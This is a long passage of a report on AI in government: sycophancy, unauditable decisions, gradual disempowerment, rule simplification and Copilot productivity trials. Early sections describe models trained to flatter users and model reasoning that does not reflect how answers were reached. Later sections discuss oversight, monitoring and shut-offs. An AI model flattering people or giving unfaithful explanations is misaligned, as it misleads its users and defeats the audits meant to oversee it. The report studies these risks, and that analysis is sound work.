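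| Current alignment methods help cause it | Public debate narrows because people use similar models; assistants reinforce what each user already believes; developers' values enter public systems |
| Better alignment would partly reduce it | Nobody can establish why a system reached its decision |

Alignment (the middle row) can teach models to flatter users, although it is meant to make them safer. Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree, and an official who asks it to criticise her plan may get praise instead. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 because of such flattery, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say the incentives behind it remain. Training also steers models away from controversial answers, which narrows the range of ideas they offer. Developers could train for more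 variety, but this would make models somewhat less consistent and safe.

In a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people who wrote with help from a language model that favoured one side of an issue moved their own stated views towards that side. The experiment studied individuals, so it cannot show whether such shifts together narrow public debate.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that AI may weaken the institutions that would have to adapt to it, and that these institutions may have years to adapt rather than the decades they had in the past. They are responding to critics who expect societies to adapt to AI as they did to the printing press.

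One of their own examples supports the optimists' view. When fake advertisements impersonating public figures spread on social media in Taiwan, the government convened 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online rooms. AI software combined their proposals the same day. Parliament passed a law that made platforms liable for such advertisements, and within a year the number of these advertisements had fallen by 94 per cent. The law probably did far more than the software to reduce them, but the software helped the government consult hundreds of people quickly.

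*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues for wider use of AI in public debate but accepts that people who let AI form their opinions may become worse at reasoning for themselves. Its proposed safeguards include making AI help optional, offering several options instead of one recommendation, and requiring people to check what the AI writes.

### Why audits could fail

The remaining item in the table is what Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call "unauditable authority". A state may use force against people only under public rules, and courts, auditors and claimants must be able to check whether officials followed those rules. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think AI could make such checks impossible by combining unreliable explanations, sheer volume and restricted access.

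Human officials sometimes give false reasons too, but lawyers can cross-examine them under oath and colleagues can review their work. A model can also write out its reasoning, but researchers have found that the written steps do not always reflect how it reached its answer. There is not yet a reliable way to question a model and confirm that it used the reasoning it wrote.

A caseworker decides hundreds of cases, while an AI system can decide millions. If a proper review takes an hour, reviewing a million decisions would occupy about 600 people for a year. An agency could use more software to review the decisions, but somebody would then have to establish that this software was reliable.

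Trade secrecy, privacy law or a supplier's contract can also keep auditors from examining a system's training data or its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A parliamentary committee can summon an official, who may fear for his career and reputation, but it cannot put the same pressure on a model.

Auditors could probably cope with any one of these obstacles on its own. If there were few decisions, they could redo each one by hand and ignore the model's explanation. If the explanations were reliable, they could learn a lot from a small sample. With full access, they could run the system on altered cases to see which changes affected its answer.

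Suppose a system decides a million benefit claims and gets 3 per cent of them wrong. A random sample of 1,000 should contain about 30 errors, which is enough to reveal a problem. To find the other 29,970 or so, auditors must work out what the errors have in common. If the errors share an obvious feature, such as payslips from one employer, auditors can search for it. Otherwise, they need either a trustworthy explanation or access to the system.

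The same obstacles can protect companies from the state. To prove wrongdoing, a regulator has to reconstruct how a company made a decision, and a company can evade scrutiny by using a system whose decisions nobody can reconstruct.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say that all seven problems are already visible to some degree. For this one, however, they describe no audit that failed because all three obstacles came together, so the combined failure is a forecast. Their evidence comes from research on models' explanations and from earlier complaints about secret scoring systems in credit, hiring and policing.

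Agencies could also do a good deal to prevent it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want them to record what information a system received, which version of the model they used and what the system did at each step. Officials could then change one fact in a case and see whether the decision changes. This test does not rely on trusting the model's explanation. In one respect it works better on software than on people, because an official who has already decided a case cannot look at it afresh. The supplier would have to keep the old version available, which a government can require in the contract.

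They would also tie safeguards to the importance of the task. If a court that used AI only to draft research memos began using it to recommend sentences, the court would automatically have to tell the people affected, keep full records, require a human signature and provide a route of appeal. Better understanding of how models work would make explanations more reliable, but would not by itself reduce the number of decisions or provide access to a supplier's files.

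### When a state no longer needs its people

An audit achieves little if the government has no reason to act on it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could remove much of that reason. People influence a state by voting, but also because it needs them to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its police and army. A government that treats its people badly enough risks losing their cooperation.

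AI could reduce the leverage that workers have over the state. Suppose a state gets half its revenue from taxes on wages. If everybody stopped work for a month, it would lose about 4 per cent of its annual revenue. If AI did most of the work and wage taxes supplied only 5 per cent of revenue, it would lose about 0.4 per cent. Government staff would lose leverage too. A minister who gives an unlawful order today needs caseworkers to carry it out, and some may refuse or tell a journalist. If software did their jobs, there might be few people left who could do either.

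Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between companies and between states to push governments to hand more work to AI, until people can no longer steer the institutions that govern them. This could happen without anyone planning it. A finance ministry may automate an office to save money, and an army may buy drones to protect its soldiers. Politicians would still formally make the decisions, but they might rely on AI to advise them, write their laws and interpret existing law.

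AI could begin to weaken institutions while people are still formally in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If these teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, the institutions that employ them could drift from those values even if a person signs every document. The study draws on real conversations, but the step from individual users to whole institutions is a prediction.

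The best historical evidence comes from oil-dependent states. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, who make a similar argument, cite research which found that governments with large oil revenues and little need for broad taxation tend to be less accountable to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive even when the government relies less on its citizens. Still, AI could reduce that reliance further than oil does, because it could replace citizens' labour and military service as well as their taxes.

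The reply *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of self-described rough notes, accepts that ordinary citizens could lose influence in this way but disputes that everyone would. The heads of the leading states and AI companies number only a few dozen. If AI did what they wanted and told them the truth, it could warn them before they lost control, and a group that small should be able to agree on how to prevent it. The more likely result is extreme concentration of power among those few people. The notes put the chance that all humans lose power, despite well-aligned AI, at about a tenth of the chance of either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, though this figure is a guess.

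A benefit claimant loses her influence whether power passes to AI systems or to a few dozen people, so for her this reply amounts to conceding the main point. The notes also contain more reassuring arguments, that well-aligned AI might govern better than flawed humans and that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. How reassuring these are depends on what "well-aligned" means. A system that faithfully carries out a minister's wishes is aligned with the minister but may not help the claimant.

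*preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that Kulveit and colleagues' argument relies on the unstated assumption that institutions serve people well enough today to correct their own mistakes. If they do not, AI has less to take away, and restoring the present arrangement would be a poor goal. Perlman makes a similar complaint about idealised universities and courts.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse. In their scenario, people slide towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to notice, organise and fight over AI, perhaps before the most capable systems arrive, and argues that this conflict could slow, divert or reverse the trend. He does not show that the opponents would win. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that people's leverage comes from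 governments' dependence on their work and taxes, opposition has the best chance while that dependence lasts.

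## The case for simplifying rules and procedures first

Supporters and critics of AI in government argue mostly about who or what should do an agency's work, while a third group asks why there is so much of it. The US Department of Defense built an AI tool called GAMECHANGER to search the more than 15,000 policy and budget documents that govern it. When a new agency head there asked what his team was responsible for, his staff had taken nearly a year to find out. Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, defended the tool in The Hill's *Maligned Pentagon AI program 'GAMECHANGER' might inspire Congress to change its own* (2023), but she thought Congress could put AI to better use by condensing the documents and repealing what is unnecessary.

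On this view, much overload comes from how governments make rules and design services. AI that helps officials cope with bad rules leaves those rules in place, and may make them easier to tolerate.

### Making lawmakers carry the cost

Knill and colleagues doubt that caps on rules do much to curb policy accumulation. In 2011 Britain became the first rich democracy to adopt a formal "one-in, one-out" policy, under which ministers must remove a rule for every one they add. Eighteen democracies have since introduced such schemes. But ministries usually police themselves, and no outside body can punish them for breaking the cap. American agencies got round their cap by packing more provisions into each rule.

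Knill and colleagues would rather change politicians' incentives. They argue that those who make a law should pay for its administration and answer for its failures, so that they cannot take the credit and leave an agency to cover the costs. They also want agencies to have a formal say while a law is still a draft. Denmark's environmental agency has a procedure that requires policymakers to check whether a new regulation is feasible before they enact it, and Germany's federal employment agency negotiates with the government over labour market programmes. England's Environment Agency has no equally strong way to influence policy.

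Denmark's low levels of policy triage are consistent with this advice, though Denmark differs from Portugal and Italy in many other ways. It is less clear why politicians would follow it. Knill and colleagues expect one-in, one-out schemes to fail partly because governments are bad at restraining themselves, yet their advice would require the same governments to voluntarily accept higher costs and more blame.

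The argument for simplifying first is about laws, so applying it to AI is an inference. If software lets an agency absorb a new duty without complaint, ministers have less reason to ask whether the agency can manage it. The agency could end up as overloaded as before, with more laws to administer.

### How safeguards turn into barriers

Agencies also create work for themselves by applying rules more broadly than the law requires. In *AI Meets the Cascade of Rigidity*, Pahlka (2024) describes an American information security law that gives government software teams a menu of about 300 security controls, from which they should pick those that suit their project. In practice, she writes, teams routinely have to apply all 300. Several layers of managers must approve each launch. Most of them cannot judge which controls matter, and none wants to explain a missing one after a breach. The extra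 work can add months or years to a project. It also takes time away from testing, so the software ends up less secure.

She calls this a "cascade of rigidity", in which each level of a hierarchy turns flexible guidance into stricter instructions for the level below. She expected the same to happen to President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which told agencies to consult the public, study the effects on different groups and let people appeal or opt out. Read literally, the order could have covered the machines that have read handwritten addresses for the Postal Service since the 1960s. Agencies take four years on average to consult people on new regulations. If they did the same for AI, the technology would be out of date before they finished.

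President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so her forecast was never fully tested. Her evidence is mainly cases, several from her own work in government. They show convincingly how a sensible rule can go wrong, but they don't establish how often that happens.

Pahlka accepts that AI needs constraints, and she writes that government "will ultimately need to employ AI". She complains that reformers argue about how strict the rules should be and neglect whether agencies have people who understand their own services. When congressional staff asked her how to make an agency perform better, she suggested asking which constraints they could remove. She would probably worry about the logs, signatures and appeal routes that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want, since an anxious compliance officer could demand all of them even for a tool that only sorts mail.

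### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason to expect little from AI until organisations change. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products and the slow process by which organisations learn to work differently. A breakthrough can speed up invention without much effect on how quickly organisations change.

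The main example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric machinery did little for productivity. The gains came once factory owners had rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. An agency that adds AI to an old procedure may likewise see little benefit until it changes the procedure.

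Narayanan and Kapoor's figures on AI use date from August 2024, when 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Use has grown a great deal since then, but they say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. Safety concerns also slow adoption where mistakes could cause serious harm. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

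They also expect people to stay in control, though seldom by approving each decision. Someone who must approve everything either starts approving without checking or loses out to a competitor who skips the check. They prefer regular audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something unusual happens, and automatic shut-offs. A system should also have access only to what it needs, and people should be able to reverse its actions. They predict that much of human work will eventually consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

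The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both claims, arguing that advanced AI will not be slow to spread and that control is not enough unless the systems are also aligned. The comparison with electricity is weak in one respect, because an electric motor could not rearrange a factory, but an AI agent can use old forms and software much as a clerk does and can help design their replacements. If agents do this reliably, agencies may see gains before they redesign anything.

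### One form, summarised and redesigned

In 2024 the US Department of Education lost track of 70,000 emails in which undocumented parents had sent proof of income for their children's student aid. Staff found the emails, but too late for some colleges to make aid offers before students had to enrol. Pahlka tells this story while comparing two projects, neither of which used AI, as far as she knows. But a procedure in which people send documents to the state and officials read them is a natural candidate for an AI summariser.

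Suppose an agency pays a childcare grant to parents on low incomes. Each parent describes her earnings in a text box and emails her payslips. A caseworker spends 20 minutes working out her annual income and asking for missing documents, then decides the claim. The agency could give the caseworker a summariser that cuts the 20 minutes to eight, including the time to check the summary against the payslips. Or the agency could fetch the income figure from the tax office and ask the parent to confirm it.

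| Step | With a summariser | After the redesign, if tax records are complete |
|---|---|---|
| Parent collects payslips and explains her earnings | Unchanged | Gone; she confirms or corrects a figure |
| Staff match each email to an application | Unchanged | Gone |
| Caseworker works out annual income | Faster | Gone |
| Caseworker asks for missing documents | Faster | Gone |
| Caseworker decides the claim | Unchanged | Unchanged |

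For 100 claims, caseworkers spend 2,000 minutes on reading and chasing under the original procedure, and the summariser reduces this to 800. If tax records settle 80 of the claims, the redesign leaves 20 parents who still send payslips, and caseworkers spend 400 minutes on their claims. Using a summariser for those 20 would cut the total to 160. But if the records settled fewer than 60 of the 100 claims, the summariser alone would save caseworkers more time than the redesign alone.

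Parents with incomplete records are also likely to include people in difficult circumstances. A mother who lost her job in March may appear to earn too much for the grant, based on last year's figures. The undocumented parents in the student aid case might have had to send documents under either design. An error at the tax office carries over into the grant calculation unless the parent notices it, so parents need an easy way to correct the figures.

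A more radical redesign would stop checking the terms on which unemployed people left their last job, which takes American states a great deal of work. Pahlka, interviewed in 2026 for ChinaTalk's *Jen Pahlka*, asks whether these checks help anyone back into work. If they do not, states could drop them, and there would be nothing left to summarise. But some voters will think that a person who walked out of a job should not get benefits, even if the checks do little for employment.

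### Why pilots stay pilots

The redesigned form works only if the tax office can send its figures to the grants agency. The OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* reports that governments hold enormous amounts of data that their agencies often cannot share. The law may forbid sharing, officials may not know whether it does, approval may take months, or their computer systems may store the data differently. Only 59 per cent of OECD countries have a data strategy for the public sector.

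Government AI projects also struggle to move beyond pilots. European Commission data on nearly 1,500 uses of AI in the European public sector show 58 per cent still in planning, development or a pilot. In Britain, 70 per cent of government bodies told the National Audit Office that a lack of skills was a barrier. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found "few examples of successful at-scale adoption" and no system for pooling lessons from pilots. The OECD also lists outdated computer systems, uncertain costs and fear of risk as barriers. Weak measurement makes it hard for an agency to prove that a pilot deserves more money.

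These figures do not show that the pilots failed. The OECD thinks starting small is sensible, and the share of European projects in full use has been rising. In a comparable Latin American database, 70 per cent of projects are in use, probably because it relies on public information, which favours finished projects. Governments rarely publish what became of a pilot, so outsiders often cannot tell whether it was a cautious first step or never led to wider use.

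A supporter of adoption would conclude from this evidence that governments should invest in data and skills so that AI can spread. Someone who wants simpler rules would add that clean, shared data might remove the need for some of the AI.

### What simplification runs into

Redesigning rules and procedures is slow. San Francisco began reorganising its planning code in 2013 and was still working on it almost a decade later. California's law revision commission has spent more than two decades clearing up statutes that a single reform of the trial courts made obsolete. An agency with a backlog could install an AI summariser much sooner than it could finish redesigning its rules.

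Repeal is also unrewarding. Pahlka told ChinaTalk that she used to think people would give up a bad rule once someone showed them it was foolish, but has since found that nearly every such rule benefits someone. Legislators may also write detailed procedures because they cannot agree on a goal. One may support a health programme to keep people out of emergency rooms and another to hold down costs. Both can vote for the same rules, but trying to simplify them would reopen the argument.

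Some complexity protects people. Privacy laws that stop the tax office from sharing incomes also make it harder for a hostile government to assemble files on its critics. American hiring rules, which Pahlka criticises at length, began as a defence against politicians giving jobs to their friends. Other rules are meant to be burdensome, and a better form would not settle the political dispute over them. Pahlka believes, for example, that the people who wrote the work requirements for Medicaid, the American health scheme for people on low incomes, designed them to make the system work badly.

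A government can also claim to be simplifying when it is only making cuts. Pahlka told Big Think that DOGE reduced the federal workforce without reducing the work assigned to it. Knill and colleagues go further and describe the Trump administration's cuts as deliberate sabotage that creates failures, which justify more cuts.

### Using AI to find rules to cut

AI could at least make simplification less work. *Code Rot* (Ho, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt in San Francisco, whose codes and resolutions run to 16 million words. The tool, STARA, combines language models with information about a legal code's structure, such as its definitions and cross-references. A user describes a type of provision and the tool searches the whole code for it. The first test was to count the city's commissions, because nobody knew how many there were. The tool found all 113 on the city attorney's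 list and more than 30 others.

Next, the researchers searched for every report that city departments had to write, and found 528. About 40 were required by the city charter or ballot measures, which the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, could not amend. City attorneys asked the responsible departments about the other 488. Some departments discovered duties they hadn't known about, and others defended reports that looked obsolete but still served a purpose. In July 2026 the board voted seven to four to pass the resulting 362-page ordinance, which deleted or merged 174 reports and left the other 354 unchanged.

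The search, consultation and drafting took about two months, and the board then took 13 more months to pass the ordinance. That supports Pahlka's remark to ChinaTalk that AI can rewrite a law but cannot get it passed. Still, the city attorney said his office would never have attempted the work without the tool. A 2023 ordinance had abolished two reports and created a new one.

It is harder to say how much work the city saved. The planning department had not been producing about half of its recurring reports, and nobody had complained. Abolishing those reports freed no staff. Some of the others took effort but had little benefit. One housing report overstated evictions by about 1,600, or roughly 40 per cent, and the error went unnoticed.

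Opponents feared that the city would become less transparent, and several supervisors thought the package was too big to review. One admitted using AI to get through it. Ho and colleagues reply that reports don't improve accountability if nobody reads them, and that lawyers had examined each change. Ho and colleagues are defending their own project, but the vote and the ordinance are public. A more important limit is that San Francisco's success may not carry over to rules about permits or benefits, which depend on each other. The project targeted reports because a legislature can usually delete a reporting requirement without affecting the surrounding law.

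AI contributed less to better-known efforts than their publicity suggests. Ohio credited a tool with helping to remove about 930 rules, but 517 of them governed lottery games that the state no longer ran, and 179 were duplicate rules on horse racing. The lottery commission presumably could have identified the outdated lottery rules without AI. Virginia's agencies made most of their cuts through three years of manual review before an AI pilot began. At the US housing department, a tool misread regulations and flagged them as going beyond the law.

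Other governments are trying San Francisco's approach. New York has issued an executive order to review its archaic requirements using AI tools that Ho's group helped create, according to The New York Times' *Fax and Telegram?* (2026). Stanford Law School's *How AI is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* reports that the group has also searched the laws of all 50 states for reporting duties and drafted a model law under which they expire automatically. Governments also need to enforce expiry dates. San Francisco's rules already called for them on most advisory bodies, but a civil grand jury found that more than three-quarters had none.

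Ho and colleagues accept that a legislature might do nothing even with a perfect list of obsolete rules. They propose permanent "Sludge Units" that would prepare packages of repeals for Congress to pass or reject without amendment. This would stop defenders of a rule from removing it from the package, though Congress would first have to give up its power to amend.

### Where the three positions part

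The positions overlap. Pahlka endorsed *The Agentic State*, and Vaintrob wants simpler procurement and better data. Their disagreements come down to five questions.

1. **Do AI tools let institutions get more done?** Supporters of adoption expect large gains. Those who would simplify first expect modest ones until agencies redesign their procedures.
2. **Does AI also increase the load?** If the public and companies use AI to send agencies more, supporters see a reason to hurry. Sceptics fear that agencies will lose the ability to tell which submissions matter, and simplifiers would ask people for less.
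3. **Can officials still catch the machine's mistakes?** Narayanan and Kapoor trust audits and monitoring, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think audits could become impossible.
4. **Do shared AI systems make failures spread?** A common system is cheaper to buy and to audit, but one fault in it could affect every office at once.
5. **Who ends up making the decisions?** Ilves and colleagues would have officials set goals and supervise agents. Sceptics expect control to pass to suppliers, a few leaders or the systems themselves, and Knill and colleagues want lawmakers to answer for what they ask agencies to do.

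## Whether AI tools let institutions get more done

Most of the evidence on this question comes from trials of one product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. It summarises documents and meetings, searches an organisation's files and drafts text. In 2024 the British and Australian governments gave it to thousands of officials and asked how much time it saved them, and most thought it saved some. None of the trials measured whether the officials' offices then handled more cases, which matters most to an overloaded agency.

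### Trials of a general assistant

Twelve British government organisations gave Copilot to 20,000 staff for the last three months of 2024. Users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). The UK government publicly described this as a saving of nearly two weeks a year per person.

The average comes from a survey that 7,115 users answered near the end of the trial. Each picked a band of minutes saved, from "none or less than 5 minutes" up to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service counted each answer as the midpoint of its band, and the top band as 60 minutes, which is cautious. But the answers were guesses, and few people know how long an email would have taken them without help. Almost two-thirds of the users did not answer, and the trial had no comparison group. About 17 per cent of those who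 answered noticed no clear saving. The Government Digital Service could not establish what the others did with the time they reported saving.

The Department for Business and Trade gave about 70 per cent of its 1,000 Copilot licences to volunteers and the rest to staff chosen at random. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), it asked them all to keep a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long it would have taken without it. It received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32 per cent.

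The department also counted as a loss any time officials spent on Copilot output they threw away, or on tasks they did only because they had Copilot. This made a large difference to the results for some tasks.

| Task | Hours saved per task, before adjustment | Hours saved, after counting unused and extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
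| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

The adjustment may deduct too much, since an extra piece of analysis can be worth having. Even so, multiplying the adjusted savings by the number of diary entries of each kind gives roughly two hours a week per respondent, or about 25 minutes a day, which is close to the cross-government figure. The average for all licence holders would be lower if those who returned no diary used Copilot less.

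The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. Copilot users summarised two reports in about 13 minutes, compared with 42 for the others, and more accurately. In Excel they were slower (25 minutes compared with 21) and less accurate, although the diaries had shown time savings on data analysis. With only two or three people in each group, differences in skill could explain either result. Still, the Excel result is a reason to treat the diaries with caution, because people may feel faster than they are.

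The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time savings raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot noticed no improvement. But productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation and the department collected little data on it, so the finding is only weak evidence that productivity stayed the same.

### A comparison with non-users

The Department for Work and Pensions had a comparison group for its trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which ran from October 2024 to March 2025 and covered 3,549 central office staff. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared survey answers from 1,716 of them with answers from 2,535 staff without a licence, drawn at random from similar grades and business areas. The survey covered the time staff spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information.

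The department then used regression, a statistical method that in effect compares users with non-users who are otherwise alike, such as two middle-ranking finance officials, one with Copilot and one without. The department estimated the effects on time, job satisfaction and perceived quality of work together, using a technique called seemingly unrelated regression. This can make the estimates more precise, but it does not correct for unmeasured differences between people who sought a licence and people who did not.

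After controlling for business area, grade, gender, age, job and health, the department estimated a saving of 10 to 12 minutes. The estimate rose to the headline figure of 19 minutes only when the department also controlled for interest in AI. The department argues that enthusiasts spend longer on these tasks anyway, which hides part of the time Copilot saves them. This may be right, but the survey asked users about their initial interest only after they had used Copilot for months, and people who came to like it may have remembered being keener than they were.

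The 19 minutes is also probably an average saving per task, although the department presents it as a daily saving across the eight tasks. It matches the average of the eight separate estimates, which run from 9 minutes for meetings to 26 for searching. Those estimates add up to 155 minutes, more than a third of a 7.4-hour day, which is hard to believe when only 30 per cent of users thought they saved even an hour.

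Australia's trial was earlier and relied on users' own estimates. The Digital Transformation Agency distributed about 5,765 licences between January and June 2024. According to its *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024), 56 agencies took part and participants volunteered. Only a third used Copilot daily. In the surveys, 69 per cent agreed that it made them faster, and participants estimated that it saved up to an hour on summaries, first drafts and searches. Checking and editing the output took up some of the time saved, and up to 7 per cent said Copilot added time to a task.

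In each trial, many office workers found Copilot useful, particularly for writing and summarising. The trials were not independent, since both British departments also took part in the cross-government trial. All of them relied mainly on users' own reports, and most users had wanted the tool.

### From faster tasks to more cases

Suppose a caseworker spends 100 minutes on a benefit claim, including 40 minutes reading documents. If software makes the reading five times as fast, it takes 8 minutes and the whole claim takes 68. She can then decide 47 per cent more claims in the same time.

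In general, if a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times faster, each case takes 1 − *s* + *s*/*k* of its former time. Throughput, the number of cases completed in a given time, is multiplied by

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*).

For the caseworker, *s* is 0.4 and *k* is 5, so throughput rises to 1.47 times its old level. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law. Even if the software read the documents instantly, she would still need 60 minutes for the rest of the claim, so the multiplier cannot exceed 1.67. Any new work lowers the gain. If she spends 10 minutes checking the software's summary, the claim takes 78 minutes and the multiplier falls to 1.28.

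The same reasoning gives an upper limit on how much extra work Copilot could have helped officials do. Saving 26 minutes in a 7.4-hour day cuts the time needed for the same work from 444 minutes to 418. If officials spent every saved minute on more of the same work, they would get through about 6 per cent more. With a saving of 19 minutes, the limit is between 4 and 5 per cent.

A 6 per cent gain would be large for public administration, though not enough to clear a big backlog. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) cites official figures showing that British public service productivity grew by 0.2 per cent a year between 1997 and 2019. At that rate, a 6 per cent gain would take 29 years.

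Supporters of AI agents hope for much larger gains because an agent could do a larger share of the work on each case. If it handled 90 per cent of the work on a routine claim five times as fast, throughput would rise to 3.6 times its old level. Much of the disagreement between Ilves and colleagues, who want agents to process whole cases, and those who expect modest gains is therefore about this share, *s*. It depends on the model's abilities, whether the law requires a person to decide, and how much of the work involves visits, phone calls or waiting for someone else.

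A field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba illustrates how a gain on one task can shrink over a whole job. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that customer service staff given access to an AI assistant identified customers' problems 7.9 per cent faster, but their chats became only 1.1 per cent shorter. The formula gives this result if identifying the problem took about 14 per cent of a chat and nothing else changed. Customers rated the service 1.2 per cent higher, but were about as likely to contact customer service again within three days.

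The experiment is stronger evidence than the Copilot surveys because it compared measured times. It estimated the effect of offering staff the assistant, including those who made little use of it, so the effect on regular users may have been larger. It also lasted only four weeks, which may be too short for staff to learn a new way of working.

### Tools built for one task

An agency can raise *s* by choosing a tool for work that takes up much of someone's day, such as programming. The Government Digital Service offered 2,500 licences for AI coding assistants between November 2024 and February 2025, in its *AI coding assistant trial* (2025). Users reported saving 56 minutes a day, enough for about 14 per cent more work. But Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* notes warnings in the findings that users may have counted some savings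 twice, under different tasks, and may have been too optimistic.

AI tools could also help institutions analyse public consultations. Consult, a tool from the British government's Humphrey suite, processes thousands of responses and displays the results in an interactive dashboard. Doing the analysis by hand takes months and costs about £100,000 per consultation, according to London Daily's *UK Government Introduces 'Humphrey' AI Tools to Enhance Civil Service Efficiency*. The tool could save some of that time and money, but officials would still have to check the themes it identifies and read the more important responses.

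To judge such a tool, a department needs to know how often the tool agrees with human analysts and how often the analysts agree with each other. If two analysts working separately agree on the theme of 80 out of 100 responses, a tool that agrees with each of them on about 80 is doing roughly as well as a third analyst would.

A tool can agree with human analysts on almost every response and still miss a serious objection. Suppose three of 5,000 responses point out a fatal flaw in a draft rule. Software that misfiles only those three agrees with the analysts 99.9 per cent of the time. A department should test separately whether the tool finds rare objections, for instance by adding some to the responses from an old consultation. It should also compare the time saved with the length of the whole process. If sorting responses takes two months of an eight-month consultation, doing it instantly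 still leaves six months.

*The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) reports on a Brazilian government unit that issues decisions and adjudications. The unit's average processing time fell from 17.92 days in 2023 to 14.66 days in 2024, when staff used AI. The average number of documents per case barely changed, from 2.77 to 2.78. The study estimates that the unit's capacity rose by 22.3 per cent, enough for 352 cases on top of the 1,581 it processed in 2024.

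The estimate of 352 cases depends on how many cases were open, because the number an office finishes each day equals the number in progress divided by the average time each one takes. With 70 cases open, the unit would have finished 3.9 a day in 2023 and 4.8 a day in 2024, 22 per cent more. But if fewer cases had arrived in 2024, each would have spent less time in the queue, and processing times could have fallen without the unit finishing any more cases. The estimate is therefore of what the unit could have handled, not a count of extra cases it decided.

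The study also has no comparison unit, and the staff adopted both the tool and a structured method of working with AI. The time taken for one type of case, the enforcement of decisions, fell from 17.82 days to less than one. Faster drafting alone seems unlikely to explain that drop, since it doesn't shorten the time a file waits before someone opens it. The unit may have changed the order in which it handled cases. If so, part of the improvement came from a simpler procedure, which a unit could introduce without AI.

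### Whether AI judgement is good enough

Working faster doesn't help an institution if its decisions get worse. Forecasting is a useful test of judgement because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on the same questions. Forecasters earn points by giving high probabilities to things that then happen.

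In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (December 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August 2026. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, down from 20 points in spring 2025.

An agency could use AI to decide what to look at first. At England's Environment Agency, for example, an AI system could estimate how likely each reported incident is to be serious, and inspectors could check these estimates by visiting the sites. The agency would still have to visit some low-ranked sites at random to find serious incidents that the system had missed.

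However, forecasting skill cannot supply facts missing from the first report, and many official decisions, such as whether a claimant had a good reason for leaving her job, have no later event that settles them. For such decisions, an agency could ask experienced officials to decide a sample of cases again without seeing the first answer, though they will sometimes disagree with each other.

### Why saved minutes may not become decisions

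Officials use the time they save with AI tools in different ways. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89 per cent of users who saved time spent some of it on other work, and about 60 per cent used it to improve the quality of their work or to plan. At the Department for Business and Trade, some staff went to training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime. These uses may be worthwhile (a clearer letter may prevent a complaint, for example), but they do not shorten the queue of undecided cases in the way the formula assumes.

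AI tools may also save time where it is less useful. The Department for Work and Pensions gave no Copilot licences to frontline staff, such as those in Jobcentres. Any time its central office staff saved could help claimants only indirectly, perhaps through better guidance or quicker answers to questions from local offices.

Even when AI tools save staff time, their work may still have to wait for someone else. A planning office's staff might draft 50 permits a week while its only lawyer can approve 30. If software raises the number of drafts to 75, the office still issues 30 permits, and the lawyer's backlog grows by 45 a week instead of 20. The drafters would truthfully report that they work faster. To issue more permits, the office would have to hire another lawyer, give the current one a useful tool as well, or stop sending her the simple cases.

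Managers can turn saved time into output by setting higher targets or moving staff to where the backlog is. Esnaashari and colleagues surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in March 2025. Of those who used generative AI, 79 per cent thought it made them more productive, but only 29 per cent said it had increased what was expected of them.

Esnaashari and colleagues interpret the second figure in two ways. They suggest that AI may not have transformed much yet, since most users' workloads had not changed, but they also worry that employers will take the time workers save. Both concerns are reasonable, but they conflict, because an agency with a backlog needs to spend some of the saved time on cases, while its staff may need some of it to recover from overwork. In South Africa, which had the highest use of AI of the regions surveyed, more than half of users reported higher expectations.

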